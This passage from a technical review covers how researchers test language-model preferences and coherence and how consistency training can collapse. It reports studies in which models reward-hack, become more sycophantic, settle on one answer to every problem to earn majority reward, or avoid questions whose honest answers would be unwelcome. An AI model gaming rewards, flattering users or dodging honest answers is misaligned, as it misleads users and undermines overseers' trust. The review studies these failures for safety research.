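| Arbitrary stored answer for each pair | 25% | 25% | Every pair 100/0, 25% cycles |
| Whichever text comes first in the alphabet | 0 | 0 | Every pair 100/0, no cycles |

The alphabetical policy gets a perfect score in every design, because it responds to the text of the options and ignores their position. Translation would expose it, because the alphabetical order of English sentences would not be preserved in Arabic or Chinese. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, and also with typing errors, different option labels and long software logs in front of the question. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these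 versions.

### What the consistency conditions allow

Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so researchers state transitivity in terms of probabilities. Write *p*(*x*, *y*) for the probability of choosing *x* over *y*, and suppose that *p*(*x*, *y*) and *p*(*y*, *z*) are both at least ½. Then

- weak stochastic transitivity requires *p*(*x*, *z*) ≥ ½;
- strong stochastic transitivity requires *p*(*x*, *z*) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

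If a system chooses *x* over *y* 70% of the time and *y* over *z* 80% of the time, the weak condition requires it to choose *x* over *z* at least 50% of the time, and the strong one at least 80%.

A uniform random policy satisfies both conditions because all three probabilities are ½, which is the minimum each condition requires in this case. The first-option policy also satisfies them once the tester pools results from both orders. Both policies also satisfy a condition designed for systems with several rankings, which requires that the choices could come from drawing a complete ranking at random each time and following it. They satisfy it because drawing every possible ranking equally often gives 50/50 on every pair.

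A stricter rule requires the system to follow one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Both null policies fail it if the tester pools the two orders. If the options in each pair always appear in the order of the tester's list, the first-option policy follows that list with 100% probability and passes. A system with mild but real preferences also fails, such as a person who picks tea over coffee 70% of the time.

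These results hold for exact probabilities. If a tester asks a uniform random policy about each pair 101 times, the shares will be near 50%, but one option will always have a narrow majority. Which option wins is random, so a quarter of triples are still cyclic by majority vote, however many times the tester asks. Counting majorities therefore flags the random policy but not the first-option policy, whose pooled shares are exactly equal. Both policies pass a statistical test that allows for sampling noise.

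### Moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these conditions differ in practice. The team tested whether five models rank seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. Each prompt described two violations and asked which was morally worse. The team wrote up all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read each model's probabilities for the two possible answers directly, so there was no sampling noise.

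Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, 13 fitted a random mixture of rankings, and 8 met the 90% rule. Arbitrary firm answers would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity only 0.24% of the time, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 questions are transitive. But a uniform random policy would pass both the weak transitivity and mixture tests on all 60 sets. The 90% rule separates models with similar results on weak stochastic transitivity. GPT-5.2 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity on ten of its 12 sets and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine, but GPT-5.2 met the 90% rule on six sets and DeepSeek V3.2 on none.

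Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the triples that broke transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, and harm to physical well-being dropped from the worst violation to the second least bad. If the order within every pair in a set follows one master list, the first-option policy would produce a complete reversal. That policy would also pass every transitivity test in each order separately.

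Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid this instability. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied both the weak condition and the mixture condition, and their rankings were nearly the same. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Gemini failed the mixture condition on all 12 sets but passed it after averaging. Averaging conflicting answers pulls the probabilities towards 50/50, where the mixture condition is easy to satisfy. If every set passes the condition, the average must pass too.

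### Position bias and indifference

Mazeika and colleagues found that even strong models sometimes answered "A" in both orders of the options, which the researchers interpret as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows no ties. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money when the offer rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. A policy of always choosing the first option would have produced "A" in both orders at every price, so GPT-4o evidently responded to the outcomes. Their other evidence, that utilities fit better after pooling the two orders, is weaker because removing a position effect would improve the fit whatever its cause.

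A strong position bias can also hide a strong preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) estimated the position bias of 20 models separately from their preferences, using the Elo scale from chess, on which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The largest bias was 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option, for Llama 3.3 70B on a set of professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639 points on the same tasks.

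Suppose Llama would choose *x* over *y* ten times out of eleven if position had no effect. With a position bias of 964 points, it would choose *x* almost every time *x* came first but only about 4% of the time when *x* came second, which averages to 52%. A ten-to-one preference would therefore look like indifference. This is a reason to estimate position bias as a separate term even when each pair is shown equally often in both orders.

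The models in this study had to carry out whichever task they chose, so the choice had a consequence. In one experiment they chose between questions, most of them from Quora, and in another between professional tasks. The researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens without telling the models. On the questions, models with higher general capability had lower cycle rates (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51). Preference strength is the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%, after removing the effect of position, and ranges from 0 to 0.5.

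The cycle rate, by contrast, came from the raw choices, with the options in random order. A strong position bias pushes that rate towards 25%, whatever the model's preferences. When Wang and colleagues left out models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and cycle rate weakened to −0.60 on the questions. On the professional tasks it was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points on the professional tasks, compared with 417 for the others. Part of the apparent growth in coherence may therefore be a decline in position bias.

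They prefer the unfiltered results because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair for a claim about choices, but a claim about preferences between tasks must be based on the filtered results.

A uniform random policy would have a preference strength of roughly 0.15, because each question faced only nine others, once each, and some would win more often by luck. A policy that always chose the first option would score close to 0, because the position term in the fit would account for all its choices.

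### Noise or several rankings

A cycle rate above zero could mean that a model has one ranking and applies it unreliably. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders. The tasks were to judge which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. For each triple of items, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then compared the average shortfall with that of a simulated null model, which had a single ranking and random noise.

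In nearly all cases, the observed shortfall was larger than noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The null model covers only systems in which the probability of a choice depends solely on the difference between two scores. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong transitivity even with a single ranking of outcomes. Suppose *x* has a mean utility of 2 and *y* of 1, both with almost no variance, while *z* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The system almost always chooses *x* over *y*, but it chooses *x* over *z* only 58% of the time. A majority cycle like the one in GPT-OSS's choices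 is evidence against both models.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, each internally consistent. A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking, especially for moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

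The extra rankings also appear in questions of fact, so they aren't necessarily competing value systems. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks more like confusion about Denver than competing values. Needing only one ranking isn't evidence of values either, because the mixture model includes a term for random choices. It can describe a uniform random policy with one ranking by attributing every choice to noise.

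### Amounts as well as order

Researchers often use utilities from pairwise choices to calculate exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such calculations require the sizes of the differences between utilities to be meaningful, which a consistent ordering of the options doesn't guarantee. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested sizes directly in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, so their results concern the models' judgements about someone else.

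Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another. If the person would pay up to $300 for flight X and $380 for flight Y, and the flights cost $250 and $290, then Y is the better deal by $40. The answer to the second kind of question should therefore be that Y's price would have to rise by $40.

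The models' answers were not consistent in this way. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, and for all six the researchers rejected the hypothesis that one set of dollar values explained the average answers. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question gave significantly different results in 41.7–87.5% of comparisons. In 2.1–12.5% of comparisons, they favoured opposite offers by more than sampling error could explain. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments but 19–45% for hotels.

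A program that values every item at $500 would have had no error. For the two flights, it would answer that Y has to become $40 cheaper, because price is the only difference it takes into account. It doesn't use the descriptions of the items or the person. A program that answers "$0" to everything does worse, because its answers are inconsistent whenever two prices differ. Ford and colleagues point out that a model could be perfectly self-consistent and still assign values that the person would reject.

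### Preferences offered as incentives

If a model's fitted utilities are like desires, they might affect how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. Three domains compared lives saved across religions, animal species and countries, and the fourth compared political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 fits.

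Part of that accuracy could come from always picking the larger number. Outcomes in three of the domains include a number saved, and a program that followed this rule would fit a utility function almost perfectly. The rule cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 92.1% for policies, which have no such numbers.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won a competition. This outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models judged the two pieces without seeing which outcome each was written for. Pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7–53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model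 and task showed a reliable improvement, and larger gaps in utility made no difference.

The test could detect better work. Telling the models directly to make an effort improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and those pieces won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the win rate to 61.2%. The models also responded to the sponsor's cause, and a harmful one lowered the win rate to 40.5% against a prompt that named no cause. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that the models had probably learned in training to avoid, so this effect may have little to do with the models' fitted utilities.

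The result is strong evidence against assuming that models are motivated by how they rank outcomes, but weaker evidence that they have no preferences. A model may work equally well regardless of its preferences, as a conscientious translator might for a charity they love and one they find dull. It may also not believe that the sponsor exists. Other behaviour might follow the ranking more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

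### A procedure for pairwise tests

A tester should ask about every pair in both orders and compare the two sets of answers before pooling them. The most useful number at this stage is the share of pairs for which the preferred outcome changes when the order is reversed. It is 100% for a policy that always picks the first option, 50% for a uniform random policy that answers once in each order, and 0% for a system that responds only to content. Fitting a position term then shows how strong a preference the position bias could hide.

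Transitivity should be measured together with preference strength. If strength is near zero, the absence of cycles is not evidence of coherent preferences, because a system without preferences has none that could form a cycle. Real indifference should disappear when one option is clearly better, so the test should include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as $10 against $500,000. GPT-4o's choices between money and a car passed such a check.

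The null policies should go through the same code as the model, with the same number of samples and the same rule for ties, because a random chooser's score depends on the test's design. They should include some that respond to irrelevant features of the text, such as its length, its alphabetical position or the largest number in it. Rewording or translating the outcomes can then show whether the model relies on such features.

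The last step is to use the fitted utilities to predict some other behaviour, chosen before seeing the results. This test needs a positive control, such as the instructions to make an effort, because a null result could otherwise just mean that the measure is insensitive.

### Why coherence in capable models is still informative

The largest models in *Utility Engineering* had far fewer preference cycles than arbitrary answers would produce. A few hundred fitted numbers can predict choices on thousands of unseen pairs only if those choices depend on some property of each individual outcome. *Utility Engineering* balanced the order of the options and found stable rankings across languages, so the remaining explanations mostly involve what the outcomes mean.

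There is also some evidence from inside the models. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple statistical readouts of a network's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Different models also tend to agree. In the experiment with Quora questions, the median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79.

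Much of this agreement may come from training on similar text about what people consider good, bad or interesting. Wasson and colleagues stress that a process with no moral content could also rank moral violations consistently. But a learned ranking can affect what a model does, whatever its origin. The models that Wang and colleagues tested consistently avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and then answered the questions they had chosen instead. This is a practical concern for anyone deploying an agent that selects its own tasks, even if the agent works no harder for the outcomes it ranks highest.

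## What happens when a model is trained to be consistent

The constant policies discussed so far are programs that a tester writes on purpose, but training can also produce them. When developers reward a model for agreeing with itself, giving one answer to everything may be the easiest way to earn the reward, and in several experiments the model ended up doing this.

### A loss that every constant function minimises

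A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general consistency loss as

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\big[d\big(f(x,\tau_1),\,f(x,\tau_2)\big)\big].$$

Here *x* is a question, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are two versions of it (such as two wordings), *f* is the model's output, and *d* is a distance that is zero when two outputs are the same. If *f* always returns the same output *c*, every term is *d*(*c*, *c*) = 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest value it can take. The formula doesn't include the right answers, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor them over *c*.

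The loss is also zero for any function that depends on the question and ignores the version, including both an ideal model and a lookup table keyed to the question. A uniform random policy reaches zero only if *d* compares probabilities instead of sampled answers, as the paraphrase metrics do.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely. Some faults, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), only become visible when someone compares a model's answers to related questions. They advise adding an ordinary loss, based on data or rewards, "to prevent trivial solutions". Their framework also includes relations that some constant policies break. For example, a model that answers "true" to everything breaks the rule against calling two contradictory statements both true. A penalty for breaking the axioms that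 Andrews tests is weaker in this respect, since a program that always splits its budget 50/50 would never incur it.

### A medical model that learned to say "Yes"

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. They wanted it to give the same answer to "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" for the same chest X-ray. They froze the model and trained a small add-on, about 0.1% of the model's size, to make the model's yes/no probabilities match across wordings.

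Within one epoch (one pass through the training data), the model was answering "Yes" to every question, whatever the image. Its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, the share of questions whose correct answer was "Yes".

They then added an accuracy term, which penalises the model for giving the right answer a low probability under either wording. They weighted the two terms equally and trained the model on 500 pairs of questions with known answers. The table gives results on 158 test questions, half with the answer "Yes". The margin is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No".

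| Training | Answers that flip with wording | Average change in margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 1.63 | 84.2% |
| Consistency only | 0% | Near 0 | About 50% |
| Consistency and accuracy | 4.4% | 0.33 | 82.3% |

Anyone choosing by flip rate alone would pick the collapsed model. The model trained on both terms made three more mistakes than the original, a difference chance could easily explain, and it answered "Yes" 76 times and "No" 82 times. On 250 questions from a Spanish X-ray collection it had not been trained on, its flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and its accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Giving the accuracy term more weight reduced the gain in consistency, which suggests the labels alone did not produce that gain.

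Sadanandan and Behzadan explain the collapse by noting that the model can ignore its input more easily than it can learn which questions mean the same. The formula for their loss shows one such shortcut. If two wordings have margins *m* and *m*′ and probabilities of "Yes" *p* and *p*′, the loss simplifies to

$$\tfrac12\,(p-p')(m-m').$$

Before training, the model had a margin of 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?", which gives a loss of 3.05. Adding 5 to both margins leaves the gap between them unchanged but pushes both probabilities close to 1, so the loss drops to 0.06. A general bias towards "Yes" therefore removes most of the loss for this pair without teaching the model anything about the wording. This can't be the full explanation, because the gap between margins also nearly disappeared in the experiment.

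The accuracy term penalizes the shortcut. When half the answers are "Yes", the best constant policy is to report 50%, which gives a loss of 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 per pair. A model that assigns probabilities near 1 to the correct answers can bring both terms close to zero.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can lead to the same result. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the most common one. The average reward on a problem equals its modal-answer share, so the training directly maximises one of the simplest coherence metrics.

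At first this worked well. The model's accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled at its peak, and on two of the three training sets it matched a model trained with the true answers. On the largest set, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example. After 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority reward, Qwen2.5-3B could still solve two problems but gave 0 as its final answer to both. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because every attempt ended in 0.

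A model earns no more reward for giving the same answer to every problem than for settling on a separate answer to each one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority reward drives a model towards the answer it is already most likely to give on each problem, right or wrong. This helps explain the early gains, since a model that is right 60% of the time on a problem moves towards 100%, but a model whose most likely answer is wrong moves towards giving that answer every time. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that models go on to give one answer to every problem when that is easier to learn than solving the problems. When training without labels works is still an open question, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). A practical safeguard is to check accuracy on a small labelled set and stop training when it peaks.

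### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers met a similar problem earlier, when they tried to find out without labels what a language model knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search. This method turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a linear probe on the model's internal activity to give each text a probability of being true.

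Write *p*⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for that of the "No" text. The two should add up to 1, so the consistency term is (*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)². A probe that always reports 0.5 makes this zero, so Burns and colleagues added a confidence term:

$$L=(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The 0.5 probe now has a loss of 0.25. More generally, a probe that always reports the probability *k* has a loss of (2*k* − 1)² + *k*² = 5*k*² − 4*k* + 1, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at *k* = 0.4. A probe that separates the two texts can approach a loss of zero. The confidence term alone would not be enough, because a probe that always reports 0 makes that term zero.

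The loss is zero only if both squares are zero. The smaller probability must then be 0 and the larger 1, so the probe gives every question a firm "Yes" or "No". But the formula does not restrict which questions get which answer. With *n* questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign the answers, all with zero loss. They include the correct answers, their exact opposites, and answers based on any arbitrary feature of the questions, provided the probe's answer flips between the two texts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

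Answering "Yes" to every question also gives zero loss, and Burns and colleagues block it in another way. They subtract the average activity over all "Yes" texts from the activity on each one, and do the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe's average score, before conversion to a probability, is then the same for both groups. Answering "Yes" to everything would require high scores for all the "Yes" texts and low scores for all the "No" texts, which is impossible if the averages are equal.

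The method was more accurate than the models' own adjusted answers, averaging 71.2% against 67.2% over five models and ten datasets. A probe trained with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues scored the method using the better of the two ways to match the probe's outputs to "Yes" and "No", because swapping true and false does not change the loss.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that probes find the other solutions in practice. They took film reviews and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random. Many probes trained on the language model Chinchilla learned to detect the added word perfectly, and their accuracy at judging whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

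The theorem shows that such probes exist, but which one training finds depends on what stands out in the model's activity. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard method for finding the main direction of variation gave similar answers without using the consistency rule. Much of the consistency method's success may therefore come from truth being prominent in the original datasets. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts leaves the next most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge.

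More recent tests support this. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well several methods judge whether political statements are factually correct. Nearly all of the methods tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Subtracting the averages can also remove information about truth. If every claim in the training set is correct, the true statements are exactly the ones ending in "Yes", and the probes did much worse in that case. They did as well as usual or better when every claim was incorrect, even though the same argument should apply.

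### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a richer kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels *D* that the pretrained model finds natural as a whole. It scores the set by

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label *y*ᵢ from the item *x*ᵢ and all the other labelled items. *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, and *α* sets the relative weight of the two terms.

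Giving every item the same label would do well on the first part, because a model that has just read 160 examples marked "True" predicts "True" for the next one. The second part guards against this. When the task is to compare two responses, the data include both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and exactly one of them must be true. Labelling everything "True" or everything "False" breaks this rule on every pair. When the search finds a conflicting pair, it tries the consistent labels for that pair and keeps the best.

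Without the logical rule, the search almost always collapsed to a single label on Alpaca, a set of such comparisons, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The rule for TruthfulQA is weaker and could not be relied on to prevent collapse. It requires only that two different answers not both be true, so labelling every answer "False" satisfies it.

With the rule, the method reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, close to the 92.0% from training on correct labels. On Alpaca it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators. Contrast-consistent search reached 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca.

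The improvement probably comes more from the pretrained model than from the logical check. Wen and colleagues consider predictability the more important part of the score, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that a related method succeeds when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generated the data. The pretrained model can also distinguish truth from its opposite, since it assigns a higher probability to "honesty is more harmless than lying" being true than to it being false. But the method can only find concepts that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. A rule such as "the longer response is better" would also pass the logical check, so the method works only if the model associates the task more strongly with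 helpfulness than with length.

### When the consistent behaviour is bad

A model can also become more consistent by settling on behaviour that its developers do not want. Africa and Mani tested this on 108 "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. They started from seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and induced four faults:

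- reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is graded;
- emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour after training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice;
- sycophancy;
- reliance on spurious correlations, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs. Five retrain a model on its own outputs, which it has selected, revised or scored. The other two train it to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its answers or its internal activity. The last two columns below give the change in how often the fault occurred under these two methods, in percentage points.

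| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer | Matching answers | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens behaviour that is stable across prompts and samples. A majority vote over three samples shows how this could work. If a model misbehaves in 30% of its samples, the vote selects misbehaviour only 22% of the time, but if it misbehaves in 60%, the vote selects it 65% of the time. Consistent with this, the difference between a small and a large model's outputs was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

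However, most of the improvement occurs without selection. Retraining models on their own single most likely answers reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points. This control barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), whereas having the model revise its own drafts raised it by 7.8 points. Selecting or revising answers therefore seems to contribute more to the rise in sycophancy than to the drop in reward hacking.

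Consistency training can also reduce sycophancy, as earlier studies found in ordinary models, whose answers to neutral prompts are usually sound. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the models were often sycophantic even on neutral prompts, so the training copied the fault. The increase in sycophancy averaged 19.8 points in base Llama models but was close to zero in versions already trained to follow instructions. The faults were artificial, and the study did not cover models that scheme against their developers.

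Unlike an empty policy, a sycophantic one uses its input. If a user says "I don't think the answer is 8. Is it?", a sycophant says "No", while a program that always says "Yes" doesn't change its answer. Africa and Mani's test does not distinguish the two, because it checks only whether the model confirms a user's wrong answer, which the program also does.

The difference affects which remedies work. MedGemma's collapse was obvious from its accuracy on balanced questions. But Africa and Mani made their models sycophantic by training them on problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. Confirming every answer is 100% accurate on those problems, so an accuracy term would discourage it only if the labelled data also included problems in which the user is wrong.

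### What each remedy removes

An information term rewards a policy whose outputs depend on the input, usually measured by mutual information, *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), which is the uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty left once the input is known. With four options, the constant policy scores 0 − 0 = 0 bits and the uniform random policy scores 2 − 2 = 0 bits. A lookup table that uses all four answers equally often scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits, the maximum, even if its answers are arbitrary.

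*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) tested such an information term in a different setting. One network saw examples of a rule and sent eight symbols to another, which had to apply the rule to a new input. When the reward depended only on the second network's success, the first drifted towards sending the same message for every rule, and the pair solved 2.3% of new three-step rules. Adding the information term raised this to 15.0%. A different reward that doubled the number of distinct messages for the basic operations did not help, and the pair solved only 1.9% of the new rules.

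| Addition to consistency | Degenerate policies it removes | Bad policies that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Constant, random and arbitrary policies, if the labels are balanced | Policies that are right on the labelled cases and wrong elsewhere |
| Confidence term | Equal odds for everything | Always "Yes", or any arbitrary firm answers |
| Subtracting averages, with a linear probe | Always "Yes" | Any prominent feature that divides the questions |
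| Information term | Constant and uniform random policies | Lookup tables and sycophancy |
| Logical constraints | Constants that break them | Any rule that obeys them, such as "longer is better" |
| Predictability under a pretrained model | Labels that the model finds unnatural | The model's own misconceptions and other prominent concepts |

Labels rule out more bad policies than the other methods do, but they are scarce on the tasks where developers most want to use consistency, such as those too hard for people to judge. Even a few labels are useful if they come from cases where the suspected bad policy would give the wrong answer. For MedGemma, these are X-rays that don't show the condition, and for a sycophantic model, they are questions the user is wrong about.

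## Why any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal

Every metric so far has its own null policies, and every remedy leaves some of them in place. This happens because any behaviour perfectly serves some goal, so the existence of such a goal is no evidence about the system. To learn anything, a tester has to restrict which goals count, and researchers disagree about how.

### A utility function for every policy

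Call the full record of a run its history, $h=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T,a_T)$, where the system observes $o_t$ and then takes action $a_t$. A deterministic policy π picks one action for each possible record so far. Now define a utility function over histories:

$$U_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_t=\pi(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t)\text{ for every }t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A system that follows π always gets a utility of 1, whatever its environment does. This is the highest possible utility, so π maximises expected utility. A policy that departs from π at some point with probability *d* has an expected utility of 1 − *d*.

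For a program that always answers "A", this function gives 1 to a transcript that contains only As and 0 to any other transcript. For an arbitrary lookup table, it gives 1 to the transcripts that match the table and 0 to the rest. The tester has to know the policy before writing the function, so they can't use the function to predict anything they couldn't already predict from the policy.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah uses a construction of this kind to argue that everything looks like a maximiser of expected utility, including many harmless things. He is responding to the common argument that a superintelligent system will avoid giving something up for nothing in return, so it will look like a maximiser of expected utility, and that such maximisers are dangerous.

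Shah's version awards one unit of utility for each prescribed action. A commenter pointed out that if a run can end early, disobeying the policy can earn more than following it. Suppose the policy switches the system off at the first of ten steps. Following it earns 1, but disobeying once and then following it for the other nine steps earns 9. The all-or-nothing version above avoids this problem.

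This result is consistent with the tests of pairwise choices, where a program with arbitrary stored answers produced cycles in a quarter of triples. A program that picks a kayak over a parrot, the parrot over a car and the car over the kayak has no ranking of the three items. But $U_\pi$ ranks histories, in which a kayak offered against a parrot and a kayak offered against a car are different options. Preferences specific to each question cannot form a cycle, so the tests find cycles only because the tester has assumed that a kayak is the same option in both questions. That assumption is sensible, but it restricts the goals under consideration and doesn't follow from the axioms.

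Random policies need separate treatment because they can tie for the highest expected utility but can't be the only policies to reach it. If a system picks action *a* with probability $p_a$, its expected utility is the average $\sum_a p_a U(a)$, which cannot exceed the utility of the best single action. A random policy is still optimal if all histories have the same utility, because every policy then ties. Another option is to count the source of randomness as an input. A program that rolls a die and reports the result is then a deterministic function of the die, and $U_\pi$ gives 1 to the histories in which its answers match the rolls.

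### The twitching robot

Shah's main example is a robot that just twitches. In the discussion under the post, Shah settled on a version in which a random number generator drives the motors. This robot doesn't calculate utilities, but it perfectly maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to the twitches it actually makes. Shah's other examples include an agent that always takes the action "A" (the constant policy) and one that acts at random (the uniform random policy).

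This robot is different from one that wants to twitch. A clever robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would guard its power supply, because a broken robot can't twitch, and Shah agrees that it could be dangerous. The randomly driven robot does nothing to protect itself. If it breaks down, someone who claims it was pursuing a goal can simply say that breaking down at that exact moment was part of the history it ranked highest.

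One might hope to exclude such cases by allowing only simple utility functions, since "whatever the robot in fact does" hides a long list of twitches. But a commenter supplied a simple function for a robot that twitches at every step:

$$U=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}3^{-t}\,\mathbf 1[\text{twitch at step }t].$$

The twitch at step *t* is worth $3^{-t}$, and all later twitches together are worth half of that. The robot should therefore twitch now even if it can never twitch again afterwards, so it has no reason to acquire resources or defend itself. The same formula, with "answer A" in place of "twitch", fits the simplest constant policy. Requiring goals to be simple therefore excludes complicated lookup tables but not this formula.

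A critical reviewer of Shah's post accepts its core argument but thinks the claim Shah refutes, which some people may have believed, is probably not what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky meant in the works Shah cites. On the reviewer's reading, coherence arguments start from an agent that already has goals and show that expected utility is the right way to model it. The reviewer also questions Shah's suggestion to build AI systems that are not goal-directed, because goal-directed systems may be needed to defend against dangerous ones, and thinks researchers should look for assumptions under which the theorems do constrain behaviour.

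The first reservation may be right about the history, but it is consistent with the main point about coherence scores. If the argument runs from goals to coherence, it doesn't justify inferring goals from a coherence score. The second reservation is a research programme, and any success it has will come from the added assumptions.

### Zero rewards and reversed rewards

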